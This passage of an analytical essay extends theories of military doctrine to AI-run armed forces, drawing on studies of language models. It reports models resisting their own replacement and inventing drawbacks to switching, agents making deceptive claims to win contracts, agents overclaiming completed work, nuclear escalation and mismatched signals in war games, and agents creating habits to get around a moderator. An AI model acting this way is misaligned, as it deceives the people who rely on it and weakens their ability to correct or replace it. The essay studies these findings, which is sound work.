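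The structural explanation does best when a threat is growing quickly and the government knows what it wants, as when the US Army rewrote its doctrine between 1939 and 1941. Danger alone was not enough in the 1970s and 1980s, when the threat was familiar and the Army no longer trusted civilian policy to stay the same. When the threat is low, the safest prediction is that an army will keep whatever worked in its last war, as the US Army did in 1949 and 1993. The interest and cultural explanations can both account for this, because the old doctrine protects careers and feels right to the officers who won with it.

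The Athenia case shows why outside pressure may not simply take over once war begins, although Rhodes's point about drones might suggest that it does. Legro argues that militaries are particularly influential in wartime because they have most of the expertise, outsiders struggle to follow complex operations, and there is little time to change a plan. Wartime danger can therefore give civilians a reason to intervene but leave them less able to do so.

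These claims are compatible if they apply to different decisions. In 1937 the British cabinet had months to decide whether to prioritize bombers or fighters, and it overruled the Air Staff. In 1939 Hitler could order his submarines to show restraint, but he could not check what a captain saw through a periscope. So to predict how a military will fight, we need to know how much time and expertise its political leaders have, as well as how dangerous its enemies are.

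## What does organizational interest predict for a force run by AI?

Political leaders would have little time to check the plans of an AI-run force, and few people could retrace how the AI had reached them. The interest explanation predicts that an organization's own preferences matter most under such conditions. But Posen, Snyder and Van Evera traced those preferences to the situation of human officers, and a language model has no rank, salary or pension. To extend their theory to AI, we have to ask what each cause in it depends on, and whether an AI-run force would still have that.

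### What each cause needs

| Cause of the preference for offense | What it needs | Would an AI-run force have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A single employer, scarce promotions, fear of obsolete skills | People whose careers depend on the force | Only among the remaining officers |
| Prestige, protection from critics | Someone who gains from public support | Yes: officers and suppliers |
| Growth, autonomy | Someone or something that gains from money or freedom of action | Yes: officers and suppliers, and possibly the AI systems |
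| The need for a script | A planner whose success depends on events going as planned | Yes |
| Simplification | A planner without time to work through every case | Less than a human staff |
| The duty to look for threats | An analyst who pays more for a missed threat than for a false alarm | Yes, if training penalizes misses more heavily |
| Bad relations with civilians | Planners with something to defend against their government | Mainly among officers |
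| Belief in one's own propaganda | Planners who learn from the organization's own arguments | Possibly, through training text |

A duty to look for threats can lead an AI system to overstate them even though it has no career to advance. Suppose developers train a warning system with a penalty for missing an attack that is twenty times the penalty for a false alarm. The system will do best if it reports an attack whenever the chance of one is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. A planner that assumes each report means an attack is likely will overestimate the danger, much as human officers may when they study threats all day.

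### If careers caused the preference

In 1934 the Japanese admiral Suetsugu Nobumasa declared that his navy could accept even war with the United States "if it will get us a budget", according to Van Evera. An AI planner has no reason to think this way unless its training or instructions give it one. If officers' career interests are the main cause of militaries' preference for offense, an AI-run force should prefer offense less strongly than a human force does.

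The remaining officers would still have careers, but a larger force would help those careers less, because growth would mostly mean more drones and computers, which need few senior officers.

Officers also keep quiet to protect their careers. In the 1960s many US Air Force officers saw serious flaws in the RS-70, a proposed reconnaissance and strike aircraft. They said nothing because contradicting their chief of staff would have ended their careers, and Congress almost forced the administration to build the aircraft. An AI planner has no promotion to lose, so it should be freer to report that a favored weapon or plan will not work.

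### If planning caused it

Posen's argument about uncertainty applies to any planner whose success depends on its plans working, but part of it should be weaker for an AI. Suppose an enemy could invade by any of six routes, so the defender needs six plans. A human staff may have time to prepare only two of them properly. An AI staff could prepare all six, so it would have less need for a fixed rule such as "attack is the best defense".

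But the AI staff would not know which route the enemy will take, or whether the enemy has found a seventh route. Attacking reduces this uncertainty as much for a machine as for a person. If reducing uncertainty was the main reason human forces preferred offense, an AI-run force should prefer it about as strongly.

Training could strengthen the preference for attack. Developers might train a planning system on millions of simulated wars and reward the plans that win. If the simulated enemy reacts slowly or predictably, bold attacks will win too often and the system will learn to favor them. The German general staff got the result it wanted from its 1912 war game by weakening the defenders, but a careless simulation could produce the same bias by accident. A simulated enemy that learns to exploit overextended attackers would make the system less inclined to attack. The prediction therefore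 depends on how developers test plans as well as on how uncertain war is.

### The officers who remain

Human officers have the most obvious interest in an AI-run force, and their treatment of drones suggests how they might respond to AI. *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution* (Scharre, 2014) compared two nearly identical American drones. The Army's Gray Eagle took off and landed automatically, and enlisted soldiers directed it from a console. An officer in a flight suit flew the Air Force's Predator with a joystick.

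The Air Force and the Army both welcomed drones but resisted uses that threatened their own roles. The Air Force resisted technology that would let one person control several aircraft, and failed to comply when Defense Secretary Robert Gates directed nearly $50 million to that technology in 2010. The Army accepted the technology but refused to fly its drones remotely from the United States, partly because it feared that the Air Force would then take them over. Scharre attributes most of this resistance to identity, since pilots see their job as flying and soldiers see theirs as deploying. But controlling several aircraft at once would have reduced the Air Force's need for pilots, and the Army was protecting its aircraft from a rival, so organizational interest also explains their behavior.

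Officers who follow this pattern can be expected to let AI sort data and draft options but insist that a human commander decide. The Chinese military's official newspaper, the People's Liberation Army Daily, has taken this position for years. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, the political scientist Jaehwan Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles for combinations of keywords. The number that explicitly gave the commander final authority or responsibility when AI is involved rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

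Most of this rise reflects growing coverage of AI. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems increased from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share of these articles asserting the commander's authority rose only from about 4.7 to 6.1 percent. The paper's position on commanders did not change as its coverage of AI became more enthusiastic.

Organizational interest could explain the paper's position, because it reserves for officers the part of the work that gives them the most power. The paper also defends commanders mainly as professionals. Lim found that articles used operational arguments well over twenty times as often as arguments about the Communist Party's control.

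There are other good explanations. The paper's main argument is that only a person can bear responsibility for war, and many people with no military career to protect believe this too. The paper is also the organ of the Central Military Commission, which the Chinese leader Xi Jinping chairs, and it prints nothing without authorization. As Lim points out, its articles show what the institution is willing to say, not what officers privately think. Organizational interest would have better support if officers whose jobs AI could do defended human authority more strongly than officers whose jobs are safe.

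An interest in keeping authority does not by itself determine a doctrine either. It may favor offense, because commanders can debate an attack for weeks before ordering it, while a defense against missiles may have to react in seconds and so leave more to machines. But a slow defense based on fortifications and reserves would also leave many decisions to commanders.

Officers could influence an AI-run force even if they lost the power to decide, because they would still write many of the reports it relies on. Lim expects this to be a problem in China, where purges have left only two of the Central Military Commission's seven seats filled. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate how ready their units are, and an AI that uses their reports will overestimate that readiness. At the end of 2025, the commission issued rules against "fabricated training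 results". The danger is smaller for systems that rely mainly on sensor data, such as those that pick out targets in images.

Van Evera thinks that officers who wanted a larger force have exaggerated the enemy's strength to governments. Such officers could also exaggerate it to an AI planner, which might then recommend an offensive doctrine that served their interests, even if the AI had none of its own.

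### The companies that supply the systems

Van Evera mentions suppliers only briefly, as employers of former officers. Suppliers would matter more in an AI-run force because they would provide the planner as well as the weapons, and could change the planner's recommendations with a software update.

A supplier gains when the military spends more on its products, and that spending need not be for offense. A dense air defense network could need as much computing and as many updates as a plan for invasion. The interest explanation therefore predicts that companies will favor doctrines that rely heavily on AI, whether offensive or defensive. Pressure for such doctrines should be strongest from companies that sell mainly to the military. Google has many other customers, so it is more like Van Evera's government lawyers, who can find work elsewhere, than like military officers, who often cannot.

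A model may serve its maker's interest without being asked to. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) told each model which product it was, gave it published test results for itself and another model, and asked whether the other model should replace it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89 percent of trials. It accepted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 percent, although Claude had the stronger results. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 also preferred its own successor to outside rivals.

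By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any replacement, including some with lower scores. Migliarini and colleagues cannot tell whether the favoritism came from deliberate tuning or from what the models had learned about product families. Either way, a military that asked its AI which AI to buy next could get a biased answer.

### The systems themselves

AI systems might also acquire something like an interest of their own. *Justice After Identity* (2026), a paper on language models and political theory, distinguishes three things that people tend to confuse: a model writing as though it wants to survive, a model keeping itself running because that helps it complete a task, and a model experiencing its own existence as valuable. The interest explanation requires only that the system reliably acts to gain resources or freedom of action, whether or not it experiences anything.

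Training could produce behavior that resembles the desire for growth and autonomy in human militaries. If extra forces always help in simulated wars and cost nothing, a system that learns from those wars will request them. A system whose plans fail whenever a human changes them halfway may learn to propose plans that leave little room for changes. But requesting more forces would lead to an offensive doctrine only if the system also learned that governments pay more for offense.

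*Justice After Identity* argues that today's language models ordinarily have no lasting position that could give rise to a continuing interest, but that memory, long-term goals and roles in organizations may change this. An AI-run force would probably give its agents all three.

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI models favor themselves or their group. The experiments involve software upgrades and points rather than budgets and wars, and none of them tests military doctrine.

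In their main experiment, Migliarini and colleagues gave 23 models 1,000 decisions about whether to replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better. Each model made every decision twice, once as the system already in use and once as the proposed replacement. The test results were the same both times, so a consistent model should have given the same answer. The researchers counted how often a model kept the old system when playing that system but chose the new one when playing the replacement. The rate was 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.7 percent for a version of xAI's Grok 4. It was above 40 percent for 13 of the 23 models.

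The models often justified keeping the old system by inventing drawbacks to switching, then dismissed the same drawbacks when they played the replacement. Officers similarly change their account of how easy it is to attack to suit the decision at hand. More reasoning usually reduced these reversals. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reversed itself in 69.8 percent of cases with little reasoning and 37.9 percent with a lot. The bias persisted even when the test described the old system as a known security risk.

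The models may have been playing the parts they were given. An instruction to accept replacement cut the rate for one Qwen model from 76.6 to 32.1 percent, which suggests that much of the behavior depends on the prompt. This may not matter much to a military, because an agent told that it is the bomber command's planner could argue for bombers even without a lasting preference for them. Other researchers have reported models that resist shutdown, although critics attribute some of these results to conflicting instructions.

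Rivalry between armed services is a closer parallel to group favoritism. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested 18 models for this favoritism in about 4,400 small simulated societies. In the standard version, eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. They spent ten rounds dividing points between members of both groups, then made a series of separate decisions.

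When agents lost nothing by giving points away, the group's name alone made most models heavily favor their own side. When agents could keep the points instead, the typical effect of the name fell from about 6 points out of 10 to about 2. What the agents had seen in earlier rounds then had a larger effect, adding roughly 3.5 to 8 points of favoritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.

Chen also replaced the real history with invented ones. Agents that saw everyone share equally showed little or no favoritism. In all 15 OpenAI models, agents that saw their own group favor the other side also favored the other side. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in almost every live game but favored its own group by 5.6 points after reading a history in which each group favored its own members. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly did not copy this favoritism.

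These agents were copying what they had seen rather than pursuing a gain for their group. So calling one agent "Army" and another "Navy" may not make them rivals, but giving them the records of past budget fights might. Rivalry produced that way would be closer to Kier's explanation than to Posen's. Chen's agents also rarely tried to join a richer group. Of 15 models, eight never accepted a free chance to change groups, and six more accepted at most a tenth of the time. This is only weak evidence that they lack a desire for wealth, because changing groups didn't affect an agent's own wealth.

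### Selling a plan

A force might use many agents to draft competing plans and score each agent by how often commanders adopt its proposals. The agents would then have to persuade commanders, much as a military service has to persuade its government, and the interest explanation predicts that they would oversell their proposals.

The closest experiment is in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), where agents competed for contracts in 50 business scenarios with the sole goal of being chosen. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, who compared the bidders' claims with private descriptions of what they could do. Even without permission to deceive, the six models made at least one deceptive claim in 84 to 94 percent of sessions.

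The agents then reviewed a session and revised their strategies. GPT-5 went from winning 6 percent of its bids to 48 percent, and the share of its turns that contained a deceptive claim rose from 64 to 78 percent. The share of deceptive turns rose for all six models. Steering the agents toward honesty lowered it to about 40 percent, but Gemini and Kimi then made more deceptive claims per session. Ying and colleagues treat this increase as a sign of greater rhetorical effort, although their measure counts deceptive claims.

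Training on approval has a similar but smaller effect. El and Zou (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025) had two small open models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, then trained them on the versions that simulated audiences preferred. Misleading or harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful. The starting rates were often low. Misrepresentation in one model's sales pitches rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, and disinformation in its social media posts rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. In the tenth comparison, the other model's social media posts became more accurate.

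The pressure to oversell seems to come more from how people score agents than from hardship. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tested whether agents in a simulated market communicated worse when their revenue was falling, and found no detectable effect. But the estimate was very imprecise, and could not rule out a large decrease in the odds of poor communication or more than a doubling.

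*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that AI agents often left reviews incomplete and misled users about how much they had done. The study did not test whether training caused this, but OpenAI has blamed similar false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. A military that rewards AI agents for convincing plans could therefore get plans with hidden gaps.

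An agent scored on whether commanders adopt its plans would probably promise whatever the commander wants to hear, which may not favor force. A cautious commander, for example, might get exaggerated claims for a defensive plan. Agents would oversell force if they represented units that compete for money, or if commanders preferred bold plans. Scoring agents on how their plans perform in independent tests, instead of on adoption, should reduce overselling of both plans and force, provided the tests are realistic.

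### Narrow jobs without careers

Agents may also neglect the wider purpose of a plan even when they gain nothing by it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 business and software tasks that set profit or efficiency against ethics. Teams built on Claude Opus 4.1 did better on the business goals and worse on ethics than the same model working alone.

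Part of the reason was the division of labor. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as web search or financial projections, contributed without considering them. A military staff that divided its work this way might produce a plan poorly integrated with policy. For example, an agent responsible for moving fuel could recommend a route through a neutral country because nobody had told it that keeping that country neutral was a political aim. Posen expects poor integration because officers hide their plans from civilians, but here it could occur without anyone hiding anything.

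The study also weakens the hope that planners without careers will speak up about bad plans. The officers who kept quiet about the RS-70 feared for their jobs. Some agents, with no jobs to lose, did object, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the objections often failed to spread.

Not every model behaves this way. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents nearly disappeared in the consulting tasks and a task about treating hospital patients, but remained just as large in a task about recommending news. Shen and colleagues found little or no gap in the GPT models they tested, although one scored poorly on ethics even when working alone and another struggled to follow the instructions for working in a team. Two AI-run forces with the same organization could therefore differ in how well their plans fit their governments'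 aims because they used different models.

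## What does organizational culture predict for a force run by AI?

In Kier's theory, the beliefs that officers share determine which doctrine an army adopts within the limits that politicians set. She was writing about people who spend decades in one institution, which a language model does not do. But in the experiments on favoritism and teamwork, models from different developers responded differently to the same situation. If those differences shape doctrine as officers' beliefs do, her theory can be extended to an AI-run force.

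### What would carry a culture?

Officers learn their army's beliefs at academies, in their first units and from superiors they admire. Promotion reinforces those beliefs, as when the high command took de Gaulle off the promotion list. An AI system has at least five possible substitutes for these influences.

| Carrier | Closest counterpart among officers | Who controls it | How fast it can change |
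|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Upbringing and general education | The developer, though nobody can read it all | With each new model |
| Manuals used in fine-tuning | Academy courses | The developer or the military | Days or weeks |
| The developer's written principles | A professional code | The developer | With the next round of training |
| Standing instructions | Regulations and orders | Whoever runs the system | Minutes |
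| Habits formed among agents | The customs of a regiment | Nobody directly | A few dozen exchanges |

A model's training text covers a much wider range of views than a cadet's education. A French cadet in 1912 heard mostly the case for attack, while a model is trained on both that case and the histories of what happened to the men who tried it. Writers also keep publishing new arguments for attack. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a 2025 article in the Chinese military's newspaper, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng argue that AI as capable as people would favor the attacker so strongly that "the optimal defensive strategy becomes striking first". Both work at the college that trains China's most senior commanders. But most of their article urges caution, and they warn that AI trained by humans will never be entirely free of bias. It is hard to say which of these lessons a model would take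 from such a text.

Fine-tuning on manuals, as a military might do with a system like Defense Llama, looks most like an academy course. But a manual contains the doctrine that an army has approved, and Kier looked for culture mainly in letters, journals and the ideas that officers would not discuss. A model trained on manuals may therefore learn the official doctrine without the beliefs that led officers to it, and it would miss the exercises in which lieutenants discover that the manual does not work.

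Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses to train its general-access models. The document mostly explains the reasons for good conduct instead of listing rules. It resembles a professional code written by someone outside the profession. Standing instructions, which a model receives before every task, are closer to orders than to beliefs. They are the easiest of the five to change, but one that nobody remembers to review could last for years.

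### Four predictions

Kier did not consider machines, so these predictions extend her theory.

If a model's beliefs about war come mainly from its developer, two forces in the same strategic position should choose different doctrines when they use different model families. Rivals that use the same family should choose similar doctrines, even if one has a long land border and the other is an island. This second prediction has little precedent among human armies, because rivals have often copied each other's methods but have seldom trained their officers at the same academy.

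Organizational culture also predicts that a force's preferences will outlast a change in the threat. The Indian army kept much of its British doctrine for more than thirty years after independence, and a trained model keeps its tendencies until someone retrains or replaces it. But a ministry could replace a model in an afternoon, so an AI-run force might keep an outdated preference for years and then lose it suddenly.

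Finally, a model will probably learn old doctrine from its training texts. Cold War strategists wrote a great deal about fighting with small nuclear weapons, and a model trained on their work may treat such weapons as usable even though no state has used one in war.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on these predictions. It reports a tournament between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more warheads and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

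On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The two sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options, described in words, that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Any action at the nuclear levels carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that made it more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

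Claude did roughly what it had signaled on 72 percent of turns, GPT-5.2 on 75 percent, and Gemini on only 50 percent. Claude usually kept to its signals on the lower part of the escalation scale, which covered conventional war and the first nuclear warnings. In the middle range, from a nuclear demonstration to a limited nuclear strike, 70 percent of its actions went further than it had signaled.

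The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Nuclear threat against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row makes GPT-5.2 look more reckless than it was. Its 14 percent represents two games, and in both an accident turned a lesser choice into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. The second row may also overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne ranks a threat against cities above a tactical strike, so the row also counts models that only made the threat.

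Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any of them took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, about 7 percent of the time. Payne suggests that training may have made giving way difficult, or that the models thought any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules of the game discouraged concessions. A side that chose a milder action than its opponent usually lost ground, and some scenarios included a warning that a side that backed down would lose its allies. People playing to win under these rules might not have conceded much either, and Payne had no human players for comparison.

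The games support the prediction that different models will act differently in the same position. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to a nuclear threat against cities in a 16-turn game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signaling, although one side was slowly losing territory. Payne concludes that "actor characteristics trump structural incentives". Other tests also found differences between models. In Jensen and colleagues' test, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model. In Drinkall's 90 simulated conflicts, Meta's Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Google's Gemini 2.5.

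There is less evidence about rivals that share a model. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear levels on turn 4, and their game ended by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 fought to a stalemate. The copies in each pair behaved alike, as the theory predicts, but the Claude game shows that similar opponents need not be peaceful. The two pairs played different scenarios, so the contrast may not come from the models alone.

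### What deadlines changed

GPT-5.2's behavior in Payne's games counts against the idea that each model has a fixed character. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its matches against other models. It rarely escalated, and its opponents exploited this. With a deadline, it won six matches out of eight. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

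In one of these games GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained for 18 turns. On the nineteenth, with one turn left, it ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then escalated the strikes into all-out war. Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2 often did less than it threatened, and had predicted a conventional attack.

On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out war, GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 without a deadline to 200 with one. Claude and Gemini changed much less, with Claude going from 187 to 198 and Gemini from 183 to 180. Claude still went from winning all six of its games to winning two of six, probably because one of its opponents had become much more dangerous.

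A defender of the cultural explanation could say that GPT-5.2 believed restraint is right until defeat is certain. Human cultures also contain conditional beliefs. The French officers' low opinion of conscripts, for example, supported first an offensive doctrine and later a defensive one. Payne similarly suspects that OpenAI's training, in which people rate a model's answers, taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation up to a high threshold, but he cannot confirm this from outside the company. However, a cultural explanation with enough conditions can fit any behavior, so this defense would be more convincing if someone had named the condition before the games began.

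The deadlines may not have caused the change, because Payne used different scenarios for the games with deadlines and the open-ended games. The open-ended scenarios were about allies and rising powers. Those with deadlines included one about a government fighting for its survival and one about a state that expected a nuclear attack. That state's instructions said that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and GPT-5.2 may have been responding to those words. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, though he thinks the deadlines mattered most.

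Payne also gave the two leaders personalities and nuclear doctrines. One was cautious and believed in flexible response, while the other was unpredictable and threatened massive retaliation. Payne points out that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. That is good reason to believe the models differ, but it does not show which doctrine any of them would have chosen on its own. The study also covered only 21 games, and the developers have since replaced all three models.

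### Did the families behave the same way before?

If model families have cultures, their habits should survive from one generation to the next. An earlier study, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), allows a rough check. It had older and smaller models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

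The best choice depends on how long the game is likely to last. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and never again, and let *p* be the chance that the game continues after each round. Steady cooperation scores 3/(1 − *p*) points on average, and defecting from the start scores 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation therefore scores at least as many points as defection when *p* is at least one half.

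When the game had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 88 percent. When the chance of ending was 75 percent (*p* = 0.25), Gemini's rate fell to 2 percent and GPT-4o mini's rose to 96 percent. The more successful players multiplied from one phase to the next, and GPT-4o mini died out in the tournament with the 75 percent chance of ending. Payne and Alloui-Cros call these patterns "strategic fingerprints". Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which played in only one tournament, was the most forgiving of the three.

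Payne sees strong parallels between these fingerprints and the behavior of the newer models in his nuclear crises. OpenAI's models were more trusting in both studies, at least when they had plenty of time. But in the earlier games, Gemini adapted when a match was likely to end soon and OpenAI's model did not. In the nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 changed its behavior when time was short and Gemini hardly did. Claude went from the most forgiving player to what Payne calls a "calculating hawk". The games were very different, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once. Still, the two studies together are better evidence of differences between particular models than of lasting differences between model families.

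### Reasoning in another language

A single model may also have more than one culture. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest with a state that had no nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory, and the enemy could not retaliate. Touchent instructed the models to win and did not mention civilians or morality.

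When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. When its side was winning easily, it launched in 40 percent of runs in English and never in Japanese.

Touchent then varied the language of the instructions and the language of the reasoning separately, using the case in which the model's side was already winning. With English instructions, the launch rate was 93 percent when the model had to reason in English and 37 percent when it had to reason in Japanese. With Japanese instructions and English reasoning it was 80 percent, which was not a statistically significant drop from 93. The language of the reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the instructions. But adding one sentence that ordered the model to write out all its analysis in English had itself raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, about as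 large an effect as changing the reasoning language.

Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons centers on their victims, and that a model draws on this when it reasons in Japanese. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet used moral language in 80 percent of its Japanese answers and 43 percent of its English ones. It did so without referring to history. The Japanese word for Hiroshima appeared once in 8,646 passages of reasoning from all the models. This looks much like culture in Mansoor and Murray's sense, in which people act on beliefs without noticing them.

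The explanation is a guess, because Touchent could not examine the training text. The Claude model that translated the prompts may also have introduced differences, although a Gemini model that had no part in the translation showed a similar effect. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. One of them, GPT-5.2, never deliberately chose all-out war in Payne's games but launched in at least 93 percent of Touchent's runs. Its restraint in Payne's games evidently did not come from a general refusal to destroy an enemy with nuclear weapons.

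These results weaken the prediction that rivals with the same model will have similar doctrines. If one force's agents reason in Japanese and the other's in English, the model may give the two forces different advice.

### A commander with adjustable character

Chinese researchers have built an AI commander whose character they can choose. Stephen Chen describes the system in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*. A team led by the engineer Jia Chenxing made it public in May 2024. It has full command in large computer war games at a college of the National Defense University, but China does not allow AI to command real forces. The team wanted it to stand in for senior human commanders and share their flaws, so they limited its memory and made it discard some knowledge when the memory is full.

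By default, the virtual commander acts like a calm, experienced officer who plans by recalling similar situations. According to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander*, users can also give it the style of a particular general, such as Peng Dehuai or Lin Biao. Peng, who fought the Americans in Korea, was aggressive and took risks, while Lin, who made his name fighting the Japanese and the Chinese Nationalists, was cautious.

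The cultures Kier describes are not easily changed this way. Nobody in Paris could simply have made the French army of 1935 believe in conscripts. If a staff officer can switch a planner from Lin to Peng in a morning, the planner's character explains little about the force's doctrine, and we should ask instead why the officer chose Peng. The reason may well be the officer's own beliefs, in which case human culture still determines the doctrine. A commander's style is also narrower than a doctrine, since a cautious general can carry out an offensive plan cautiously.

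### Is one model's character a culture?

Most of the evidence so far concerns single models, but a culture belongs to a group, whose members learn it from one another and often punish those who ignore it. A thousand copies of Claude may agree only because they are copies, so their agreement would not by itself show that they share a culture.

Groups of agents can develop habits that their members did not start with. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli put 24 copies of a model in a naming game. The game paired agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had a record of its last five encounters and was not told that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the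 whole group was using one letter by about the fifteenth round, and the fourth took longer.

The groups also developed preferences that individual agents lacked. In a version with only two letters, agents with no history chose the two about equally often, but their groups settled on one more often than the other. The bias appeared by an agent's third encounter, because agents responded slightly differently to the two letters once they had successes and failures to remember. A military that tested one agent at a time could therefore miss a preference that appears only when many work together.

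Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2 percent to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. At the low end, a careless supplier or an enemy could change the habits of a whole staff by introducing a few such agents. But neither letter was better for the agents than the other, and all the agents in a group came from the same model. A habit that affects whether plans succeed might be much harder to change.

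Critics have argued that such results cannot be distinguished from data leakage, meaning the models may only be repeating material about similar experiments from their training data. Ashery and colleagues respond in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). Leakage could explain why agents can coordinate, but it less naturally explains why groups built on different models favor different letters.

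Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose a stricter standard for what counts as a norm. Animals that all drink at the only pool in a dry landscape do not have a norm about where to drink. To identify a norm, they would first check that the group's behavior becomes more uniform. They would then remove the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another and see whether the pattern disappears. A pattern that persists may still count, but only if the group once enforced it. Finally, they would run the group many times to see whether it can settle on different patterns. They also describe regularities that a model inherited from training and that another community, usually a human one, once enforced.

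By this standard, the restraint that Claude showed in Japanese is probably an inherited regularity rather than a norm among agents. The naming game is better evidence of a norm, since its groups settled on different letters in different runs. But the agents had a reason to match only because the experimenters gave them points for it. Anagnou and Salge criticize much of the research for building in a reason to conform, which means it can't show what models would enforce on their own.

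Two other papers come closer to studying enforcement. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents developed norms about punishing those who failed to punish rule-breakers, just by talking to one another. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) has agents discuss what they expect of one another while they share the cost of a common good, and tests which parts of this process a norm depends on.

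Working agents have also formed habits outside such games. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes agents that shared an online wiki. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". Other agents, which shared a store of messages, developed labels such as HOLD and VETO to manage common resources, and the labels spread by imitation. Nobody has established how consistently the agents followed these customs or whether they punished violations. The wiki case would still worry a military, because the agents invented the habit to get around the person in charge.

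The objection that a model's character is not a culture is correct by definition, but it weakens the predictions less than it might seem to. Kier's explanation of French doctrine requires officers to have shared a belief about conscripts, but not to have punished anyone who doubted it. Copies of one model can share a belief in that sense, and could rule out the same plans for the same reason. The objection matters more for the prediction about rivals that use the same model. If groups of identical agents can settle on different habits, two such forces might start with the same doctrine and later develop different ones.

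### Who sets the values?

In 2026 American courts took up the question of who may shape a military's models. The developer Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

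The case was partly about contract terms, but in its argument the government also treated a model's values as something an outsider could use against the state. The French left had a similar worry about conscripts. It could limit the officers' influence on them by shortening their service, but it could not decide what the officers themselves believed.

A government that controlled the training of its own models could come much closer to choosing what its military planners believe. Culture would then be another instrument of civilian intervention, at least to the extent that retraining can overcome what a model has already learned from its training texts.

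## What does structural pressure predict for a force run by AI?

The structural explanation leads to two opposite predictions about an AI-run force, depending on how an outside threat comes to affect doctrine.

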